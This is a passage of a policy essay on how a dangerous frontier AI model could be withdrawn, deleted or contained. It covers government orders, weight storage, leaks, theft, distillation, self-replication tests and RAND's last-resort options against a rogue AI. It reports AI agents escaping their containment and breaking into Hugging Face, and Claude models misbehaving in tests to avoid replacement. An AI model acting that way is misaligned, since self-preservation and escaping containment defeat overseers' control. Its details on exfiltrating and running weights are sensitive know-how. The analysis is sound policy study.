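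On a closed network like this, the customer has to do much of the work of removing the model. The government seems to have worried more about losing Claude too soon than about getting rid of it. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it failed to help during the phase-out.

The Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline. In September it was planning to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A BBC investigation, republished in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, found that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran until about a week before the Pentagon said it had stopped. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that use ended eight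 months after the designation.

The technical work probably required less than eight months. The two sides were in court throughout, the military was using the model in a conflict, and the BBC could not establish why the deadline slipped. If officials had believed that Claude itself was about to do something catastrophic, they would surely have moved faster and accepted the damage. Still, the withdrawal took this customer more than half a year, despite a presidential order, a large budget and several rival suppliers.

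In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the ban's government-wide measures were unlawful retaliation against a critic, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Lin doubted the official account partly because the government was discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work while calling Anthropic a threat. A government that wants a model's abilities this much can't be relied on to enforce its withdrawal.

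### Products that depend on the model

The disruption from withdrawing a model depends on how a product uses it. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, lets users choose from several models. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 there on the day of the order, apologised, and noted that the other Claude models still worked. Products like this routinely add and drop models. In an ordinary retirement notice that July, GitHub (2026) gave a month's warning that it would drop six models and named a replacement for each.

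The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs, organises intelligence and other data for the military. Claude was deeply embedded in it. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude's slow removal showed such models are not simply "plug and play".

Companies could prepare for withdrawal by keeping a second model tested and ready. This would make halting one model less disruptive, but it would help little if the halt covered every model of the same ability, because the replacement would also be withdrawn. Customers would have to return to a weaker model or do the work by hand, and after a few years of relying on the withdrawn models, there may not be enough people who still know how to do it.

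### Powers to order a withdrawal

Lutnick's letter rested on export-control law, which Congress wrote for goods and technical information. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown calls the approach novel in two respects. The Commerce Department had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order.

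Export control is also an odd way to address a safety problem, because it restricts only foreigners. It led to a complete shutdown in June because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A company that had verified its users' nationalities in advance could have kept serving Americans, including any who were criminals.

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable allows such fines from August 2026.

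The Commission would usually act slowly. Its AI Office can first evaluate a model, and can demand access to it through an API or to its source code. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Anthropic objected to the June order because it believed a government should block a model only through a transparent process based on technical facts, and the European procedure comes much closer to that. But the delay matters if the model is doing harm in the meantime.

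The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, though Article 93 applies the same terms to models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. The two are nearly the same for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but recalling a copy on a customer's own machines requires the customer's help. The Act also covers only the European market, and its duties for general-purpose models generally do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. A developer could therefore obey a recall in full and still use the model to design its successor.

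In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader rule, SB 1047, which did not become law. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and all modified versions of it, so the duty would have applied to internal use as well as sales.

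An early draft was even broader, and it alarmed developers who release their weights openly. They could not switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, and they feared the bill would make them liable for failing to. Amendments limited the duty to models under the developer's control. This was fair to the developers, since a law should not require the impossible, but it meant the rule did not cover the copies most likely to escape a shutdown. For those copies, the bill had to rely on safety duties that applied before release.

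SB 1047 would also have required companies renting out very large computing clusters to be able to cut off the machines a customer was using to train or run a model, so a shutdown would not have depended only on the developer's willingness. Developers planning a shutdown would have had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that this requirement was sensible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, the narrower law that California adopted in 2025, concentrates on transparency and contains no shutdown requirement.

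None of these powers requires anyone to destroy a model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has imposed that requirement several times, on much smaller systems:

- Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. A 2021 order made it delete the resulting models and algorithms.
- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data from children through a diet app without their parents' permission. Under a 2022 settlement it had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data and pay $1.5 million.
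- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition that wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. In 2023 the FTC required it to delete the photographs and any models built from them, and to tell outside firms that held them to do the same.

Everalbum and WW had to state in writing, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied. This works fairly well against an established company, whose executives could be prosecuted for lying and whose employees might report them. But nobody can yet verify such a statement, and the owner of a frontier model would have a far stronger reason to keep a copy than the owner of a diet app.

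### Destroying the weights or sealing them away

The FTC demands destruction to stop companies from profiting from data they should never have had, and letting a company keep a copy would defeat that purpose. When the concern is instead that a model is dangerous, there are serious reasons both to destroy the weights and to keep them.

Keeping a stored copy of a model makes it easy to resume service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 a day after the controls ended. That suited everyone in a dispute over one safeguard, but during a halt with no end date, the copy would be a constant temptation. New owners might want to recover their investment, and a later government might want the model for its army. The copy could also be stolen, and a single theft would be enough to undermine the halt.

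Deleting a withdrawn model destroys the best evidence of what went wrong. Logs record what the model did, but researchers have to run it and examine its internal calculations to learn why it did so and whether it would do so again under slightly different conditions. Retraining would produce a somewhat different model, because training involves chance. Researchers can also use a model known to be dangerous to test whether monitoring tools would catch the next one. If victims are suing the developer, an order to delete the model may help the developer by destroying evidence against it.

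In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It cited the models' research value, users' attachment to particular models, and the safety concern that in some tests, Claude models that faced replacement had misbehaved to avoid it. The company also thinks models may have interests of their own. A government order to delete a model would override this promise, so a court might have to decide whether to preserve a dangerous model.

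The developer does not have to keep control of a sealed copy. It could encrypt the weights and divide the key among, say, five custodians, such as a court, a safety institute and a foreign government, so that unlocking the file would require any three of them. Researchers would submit their experiments to a secure site and receive only the results. If the custodians later decided that the copy was no longer worth the risk, they could destroy enough of the key to make the file useless. These measures would not protect against the use of any copy made before the weights were sealed.

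Smallpox offers a precedent. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, the known stocks of the virus ended up in two laboratories, one American and one Russian. In 1996 the organization's member states agreed to destroy the stocks in 1999, but they postponed the destruction, largely because scientists wanted the virus for work on vaccines and drugs. The stocks still exist. In 2014 staff at a government site in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room, so destroying the official stocks on time would not have eliminated all of the remaining virus.

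For most withdrawn models, keeping one sealed copy for a fixed period seems better than destroying every copy at once, because deletion can't be undone. The copy would be deleted at the end of that period unless its custodians agreed to extend it. The exception is a model whose theft could lead directly to mass deaths, because studying it would have to yield very valuable knowledge to justify even a small chance of losing control of it. The choice also depends on how secure the storage is. In 2026 OpenAI's own agents repeatedly got out of environments that its engineers had built to contain them, which is a reason to have somebody other than the developer store the copy.

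## Copies of the model outside its developer's hands

Storing a withdrawn model safely is of little use if someone else already has a copy of its weights. Weights are hard to contain because they are valuable and take up little storage space. A connection of ten gigabits per second could transfer a leading model's one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes, and the copy would work as well as the original.

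Copying also leaves the original untouched, so a developer will learn that its weights were stolen only if it recorded the transfer or the copy turns up somewhere. By contrast, inspectors can discover a theft of plutonium from a nuclear plant by measuring how much remains.

### Models that developers publish

Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from written descriptions, shows how little a developer can do after publishing a model. Runway put the weights online in October 2022. The model turned out to be able to generate child sexual abuse material, and in December 2023 Stanford researchers found such material in the images used to train it. Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, but volunteers posted a copy on the same site. The model still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

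After the removal, programs that fetched the file automatically from Runway's page stopped working until their owners pointed them elsewhere. But anyone who wanted the model could still get it, even though almost everyone agreed about the harm.

A government that wanted to remove an open-weight model would also struggle to find out who was using it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the investigators concentrated on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

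The committees' chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which took years and billions of dollars to remove. A model is easier to replace than that equipment because the work is mostly done in software, but it is harder to find. Huawei's equipment was bulky and came with sales records, whereas a company can download a model and run it on its own machines without telling anyone.

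The developer of an open-weight model also loses control over how people use it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless", because users can bypass them. Open weights can also help defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because Claude's safeguards had misclassified the company's work as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

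People with their own copy of a model can use it without the supplier's permission. This helps a security team whose work a cautious chatbot refuses to help with, and it would equally help someone who wanted to keep using a model after a government banned it.

A developer or regulator therefore has to decide before release whether a model is too dangerous. Transformer criticised the Chinese company DeepSeek for publishing its v3.2 model without reporting any safety tests, though it said the model was probably too weak to be dangerous. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, by Shepard and Eastland, reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release and denies ever advocating a ban on open weights. Testing matters more for open models, since the developer of a closed one can still correct a mistake after release. But a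 test can only find dangers that somebody thought to look for, and users may later modify the model in ways the testers did not try.

### Leaks by people with permission

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, but about a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

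The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central machine to switch off. Meta said that some people had tried to get round its approval process, and it asked websites to take down copies and links, but these requests made little difference. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version of LLaMA running on a laptop. In July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

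LLaMA did not threaten anyone's survival, so Meta had little reason to pursue the copies harder. The case is more useful as evidence of how quickly weights can leak. They reached the public internet about a week after Meta began sharing them with a large group of outsiders, any one of whom could have leaked them.

A developer can hide a different watermark in each recipient's copy of a model. This may deter leaks by making them easier to trace, and may help the developer identify whom to sue, but it does not recover a leaked copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked. He did not demand that the poster remove the model, and suggested only that they might credit Mistral.

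### Theft

No frontier developer has publicly confirmed that an outsider stole its weights. In autumn 2026, Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of model weights were known. One happened in October 2022, when intruders broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells tools for writing stories and making images. Its image model soon appeared on BitTorrent, and hobbyists used it to build new models.

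The lack of confirmed thefts from the largest laboratories is only mildly reassuring, because a victim has few chances to notice a theft if the thief keeps the file private, and may choose not to disclose one it does notice. OpenAI took nine days to discover what its own agents had done to Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably try harder to stay hidden.

Alper reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to access their model weights illegally. Khanna warned that China could erase America's lead in AI by stealing a single advanced model. His request suggests that Congress had little information about such attempts.

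In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights. They thought protecting weights from the most capable states would take years of further work. Barnett and colleagues similarly put weight security in their middle category of readiness, for measures that still need significant effort before they are usable. Companies can still make theft more difficult if, before it happens, they keep fewer copies, give fewer people access and monitor the data centre's outgoing connections.

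### Distillation through ordinary access

A rival can also obtain much of a model's ability by distillation, which requires only the model's answers, not its file. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to distil their models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025. The most detailed public figures come from similar accusations that Anthropic made in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory in a letter to two senators, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it was accusing seven laboratories, according to ClawBeat's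 *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report.

| Accused company | When Anthropic made the accusation | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | June 2026 | More than 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June |
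| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake.

Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. The National Security Agency and other American agencies later accused six Chinese companies in an advisory of 8 September, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

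China rejects the claim that its developers have used distillation unfairly. In February, none of the three companies had responded publicly, according to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* raises the separate objection that American developers themselves face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. That is a fair complaint about their moral standing, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place.

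It is much harder to know how much the campaigns helped. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. It had classified briefings, so it may know more than it can publish. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the public disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. The number of exchanges is a poor substitute, because a small set of well-chosen examples can be enough, while most of the answers in a collection of millions could be useless. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the view that its rivals' success comes from other companies' work.

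Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Mint that China was in effect stealing the weights of the best American models. Distillation differs from theft in ways that matter for a halt. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model and can run it the same day, while someone who distils it gets only a sample of its behaviour and still needs a reasonably good model of their own and the chips to train it. Anthropic therefore argues that limits on chips also limit distillation. The developer can stop further distillation by closing the service, but it cannot recover the answers it has already given.

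The service would have to close very quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The Alibaba campaign in the June letter averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. A rival with MiniMax's speed and Alibaba's volume could have collected more than a million exchanges with Fable 5 in the three days before the government suspended it. Nobody has shown that this happened, although Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) records one illicit distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

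Distilled models are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, according to Anthropic. If the developer of a distilled model publishes its weights, anyone can use the withdrawn model's abilities in a form the original developer has never tested.

### What proof of deletion can show

A developer that agrees to delete a dangerous model may want to prove that it has done so. American deletion orders have relied on signed statements, which don't prove that anything was deleted. Cryptography can provide stronger evidence for a single machine. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a test called a proof of secure erasure, designed for small devices such as sensors.

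The inspector needs to know the machine's total storage capacity, *M* bits. The inspector sends it *M* random bits and asks for them back. Random data can't be compressed, so the machine can store all of it only by overwriting everything else. If the owner has secretly kept *k* bits of the old file, the machine has to guess *k* of the new bits, and the chance of guessing them all correctly is 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. For an owner who kept just 100 bits, that is less than one in a million trillion trillion, and a useful model takes up trillions of bits.

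This works only if the machine has no hidden storage and cannot pass the random data to another machine during the test. Both conditions are harder to meet in a data centre. The test is also slow at that scale. Sending one petabyte, a thousand times the size of the model, over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours, and the data then has to be sent back. Inspectors may find it easier to watch a technician shred the drives.

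Even a perfect test applies only to the machines the inspector knows about. The developer may have another copy in another building, and nothing in the erased machine or the deleted file could reveal it. Inspectors can look for indirect evidence by examining records of who opened the file, checking how much data left the building and interviewing the staff. These methods may well catch a developer who hides a copy carelessly, but an inspector who finds nothing still cannot be sure that no other copy exists.

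A developer would have stronger evidence that no copies exist elsewhere if it had prepared before training the model. It could produce the weights inside a closed site, keep them there, and strictly limit how fast data can leave. A terabyte would take about three months to get out through a connection limited to one megabit per second. The same connection could carry written answers to several hundred users at once, which is enough for a research project but far too little for a popular product. A company could therefore give credible assurances much more easily about a model it has kept to itself than about one it has installed on several cloud platforms and a military network.

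### What a copy needs in order to run

Anyone holding a copy still needs hardware to run it. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in eight bits (one byte), takes up one terabyte. To run at a useful speed, nearly all of it has to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip that went on sale in 2024, has 141 gigabytes of this memory. A standard server has eight of these chips, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough to hold the model. Storing each weight in four bits halves the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality.

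Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a thief can rent one by the hour from a cloud company. It draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as a few household ovens, so satellites will not find it by its power use.

Governments therefore cannot rely on chip controls to prevent a stolen copy from running at all, but they can use them to limit how many copies run at once, which matters a great deal. One server can handle perhaps dozens of conversations at a time. A gang that wanted thousands of AI agents running around the clock would need many servers, and would have to buy them or rent them from a cloud company and explain why it needed them. Improving the model through large-scale training would take even more servers.

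A government with the same file would not face that limit. China has about 14% of the world's high-end AI compute, against 74% for the United States, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. China's share may seriously hinder it in competing to train the next model, but it is far more than it takes to run a stolen one.

In principle, developers could build models that work only on particular hardware, so a leaked file would be nearly useless to anyone without that hardware. Barnett and colleagues give this idea their lowest readiness rating, meaning it lacks even a working prototype. They give the same rating to models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

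Without such protections, each escaped copy makes a halt more intrusive to enforce. Barnett and colleagues hope that a worldwide system for monitoring compute could leave ordinary computers alone, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread. They also list monitoring of consumer hardware among the least developed measures. People who accepted inspectors in a few hundred data centres might object to monitoring software on their home computers.

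### Copies that nobody operates

So far, every copy has had an owner whom a government could in principle fine, arrest or bargain with. Some researchers worry about a model that copies itself to new machines and keeps running with no human in charge. It would have to obtain its own weights, find computers to run on, install itself there and avoid removal. It would probably also need money.

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested parts of this process and reported that two open-weight models could make working copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The models already had access to their own files and to a suitable machine, so they did not have to get past any security. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that copying a model is a fairly easy computing task.

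The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tried to cover the whole process of self-replication in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups published in April 2025. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could succeed on most of the groups when given ten attempts at each task. Models could rent computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving rapidly. In December 2025, it reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years.

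These results predate the models of 2026, which are much better at hacking, so they probably understate what current models can do. But the tests took place in controlled environments and mostly measured one step at a time. Outside a test, a model would have to complete every step while people tried to stop it, and there is no well-documented case of a frontier model doing so.

*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an escape by OpenAI's models. The agents did reach computers they were not supposed to access, but that is different from the weights getting out. If an agent's model runs only on the developer's chips, the developer can stop the agent by turning off the model, even when the agent is acting on a distant machine. This does not work if the agent has copied its weights to a machine outside the developer's control.

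An open-weight model could obtain a copy of its own weights more easily than a closed one, because it could download them instead of stealing them. Security at the laboratory that trained it would make no difference.

### Last-resort measures

If a model did spread this way, governments would have few good ways to remove it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three options for countering an AI that had spread around the world, or soon would, and that threatened an imminent catastrophe. He considered only measures that could have a global effect and that the United States might take quickly by itself.

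The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion in space that produces damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. The strongest effect would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the Earth's land about 150. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse by a factor of ten, and large data centres may be better shielded than most buildings.

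The attack would probably do more certain damage to the power grid, which everybody else depends on as well as the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and respond in kind. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this option sensibly would be met at once, and that cutting power to a particular data centre or region would usually be better.

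Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, although it would still disrupt finance, public safety and many industrial systems. The internet has few central points of failure, but one possible target is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of its directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need website names.

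Governments could also try to disconnect the internet's physical network, which has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer judges that disconnecting the whole network quickly enough to be useful would be physically impossible. A shutdown would contain the AI but not remove it, so people would still have to find and erase every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

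The remaining option is to use AI against the rogue model. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread through computers and use up the processing power the model needs, and "hunter/killer" systems that would seek out and delete its copies. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they do not exist. A hunter/killer system under tight human control might be too limited to win, and giving it enough freedom to win might make it a second rogue AI. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centres, if the rogue model could use only the machines it broke into.

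Vermeer suggests that governments might try the options in sequence, starting with counter-AI, then shutting down the internet, and using an electromagnetic pulse only if all else failed. The order matters because counter-AI that travels over the internet cannot keep working once the internet is shut down. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. His study is preliminary, and he deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating a network or cutting off one data centre.

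Those local measures look more promising for the largest models, which need powerful servers rather than phones or ordinary office computers. Somebody owns the building that houses each server and pays for the electricity. If cloud companies knew who was renting such machines and had agreed in advance to shut down suspicious ones, they could remove many copies without a nuclear explosion, but they would first have to recognise the problem. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises included a simulated meeting of senior American officials after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the officials' most pressing needs was to work out who or what was responsible. Officials who mistake a rogue model's attack for a foreign army's may retaliate against an innocent country while the copies keep running.

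## Know-how held by people

Even if a government found and erased every copy of a dangerous model, the people who built it could build another if they had enough chips and money. But people retire, forget and die, so the skill might be lost if the halt lasted long enough. The most careful study of whether a technology can disappear this way is about nuclear weapons.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi challenged the common saying that nobody can uninvent the bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if design stopped and nobody trained new designers, the world would, in an important though qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. A country that later wanted them back would have to reinvent much of the technology, even if it still had the documents. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*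 (1996).

### What the documents leave out

The argument rests on tacit knowledge. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it, and they teach children by letting them try. Explicit knowledge lasts as long as somebody keeps the documents, but tacit knowledge has to pass from person to person and dies out if nobody practises it. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flint, but they had to learn it by trial and error and can't be sure they do it as the original toolmakers did. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that nuclear weapons skills might vanish after perhaps two generations without design or production.

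Building the first atomic bomb took far more of this skill than its inventors expected. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. His colleague Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join, since the job would be easy once somebody had produced the plutonium. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. They had to learn to cast plutonium, mould explosives without cracks or bubbles, and set off charges all round a sphere at almost the same instant.

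Starting in the late 1980s, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but one said that the programs accounted for 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction pretty good if the measured force of the explosion came within 25% of it. They relied on judgement to decide when to trust the program, and acquired that judgement by working beside older designers and seeing their own designs tested. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't.

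Very few people had this judgement. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and another about seventy. The factories also depended on designers, asking them to decide whether a nick or scratch on a component mattered. Designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

If documents were enough, countries that started later should have finished much sooner. The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected show the opposite.

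| Country | Help with the bomb's design | Work began | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None from an earlier programme | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description from a spy | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 |
| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | A little, from papers that Soviet advisers had shredded | About 1955 | 1964 |

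Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos and a Soviet spy, gave the Soviet Union a diagram and description of the bomb later dropped on Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, the leader of the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people to copy it. An official wondered why he needed so many, but Khariton ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

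Britain also set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, and it had Fuchs himself and other Los Alamos veterans to help. In 1944 its planners had expected reactors and weapons together to need fewer than 400 research staff, but by 1952 the atomic programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers. The veterans knew what the finished bomb should look like but not how to make every part. For example, nobody could stop the explosive blocks from shrinking unevenly as they set, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

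These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. That usually took far more work than the design, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this, and also that the designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because a ban on nuclear testing was threatening their work. However, the laboratories' computer specialists and the few staff who favoured a ban agreed with the designers about the limits of the programs.

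### Designing a bomb from library books

The American government had already run a more direct test. In 1964 officials wanted to know which country might be the last, or "nth", to get the bomb, and Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how they worked part-time for three years using only unclassified sources, starting in a university library. Much of what they needed came from Atoms for Peace, an American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology abroad. When they wanted to run an experiment, they could send a written description through an intermediary to experienced bomb designers, who calculated what would have happened.

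The three physicists handed in their bomb design in 1967. A weapons designer eventually told them it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. One of the three, Dave Dobson, said their big advantage over the wartime physicists was knowing that a bomb could work.

Nautilus concludes that the scarce ingredient was plutonium or uranium, not scientific know-how. The Nth Country Experiment shows that a small team can design a crude bomb without a ten-year apprenticeship. But the three physicists never built one, so they avoided the casting, machining and assembly that occupied so many people at Los Alamos. They also got reliable experimental results from experts without learning to do the experiments themselves. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had mostly worked on compact modern weapons, in which a small error can ruin the explosion, whereas a large, simple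 bomb leaves more room for mistakes.

Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone with the nuclear material could build a crude bomb from plastic explosive and a pair of kitchen mixing bowls. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried it. Taylor later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which held that the builders would need hands-on experience in several fields. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put a crude device together fairly quickly. They added that South Africa's programme took some short cuts and American intelligence still followed it in reasonable detail.

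Outsiders have more time to notice a project if it lacks skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. One of his examples is Livermore, whose staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Their first two bombs, in 1953, still barely exploded, and one left its tower intact. Ambition was partly to blame, though, because they had chosen to try a new material.

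Dennis also points out that equipment can replace skill. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Equipment is not always enough, however. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its nuclear programme in the 1980s but was still short of skilled staff in 1991. One inspector suggested that a bomb built to its design might go off if it fell off a desk.

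A single missing skill may delay a project only briefly. Iranian engineers had all the parts and information they needed to make centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of their machines broke apart. Carrigan (2007) explains in *Learning to build the bomb* that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance the rotors. The engineers found the cause themselves after losing a number of centrifuges, which probably delayed them by some weeks.

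### Fogbank

The United States lost a skill of this kind by accident. In the 1980s, the government made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. It then stopped, and when it wanted more to refurbish ageing warheads, it no longer knew how to make it. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes the official explanation that the agency responsible had kept few records and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

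According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the government spent $69 million on the problem. The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 and was delayed by a year. In 2009 a government spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*) that all the difficulties with Fogbank were over.

Los Alamos scientists later traced part of the trouble to an impurity. The original ingredients had contained it, but modern purification removed it, and the material did not work properly without it. The workers of the 1980s had never realised that the impurity mattered, so they could not have passed this on through better records or a longer handover.

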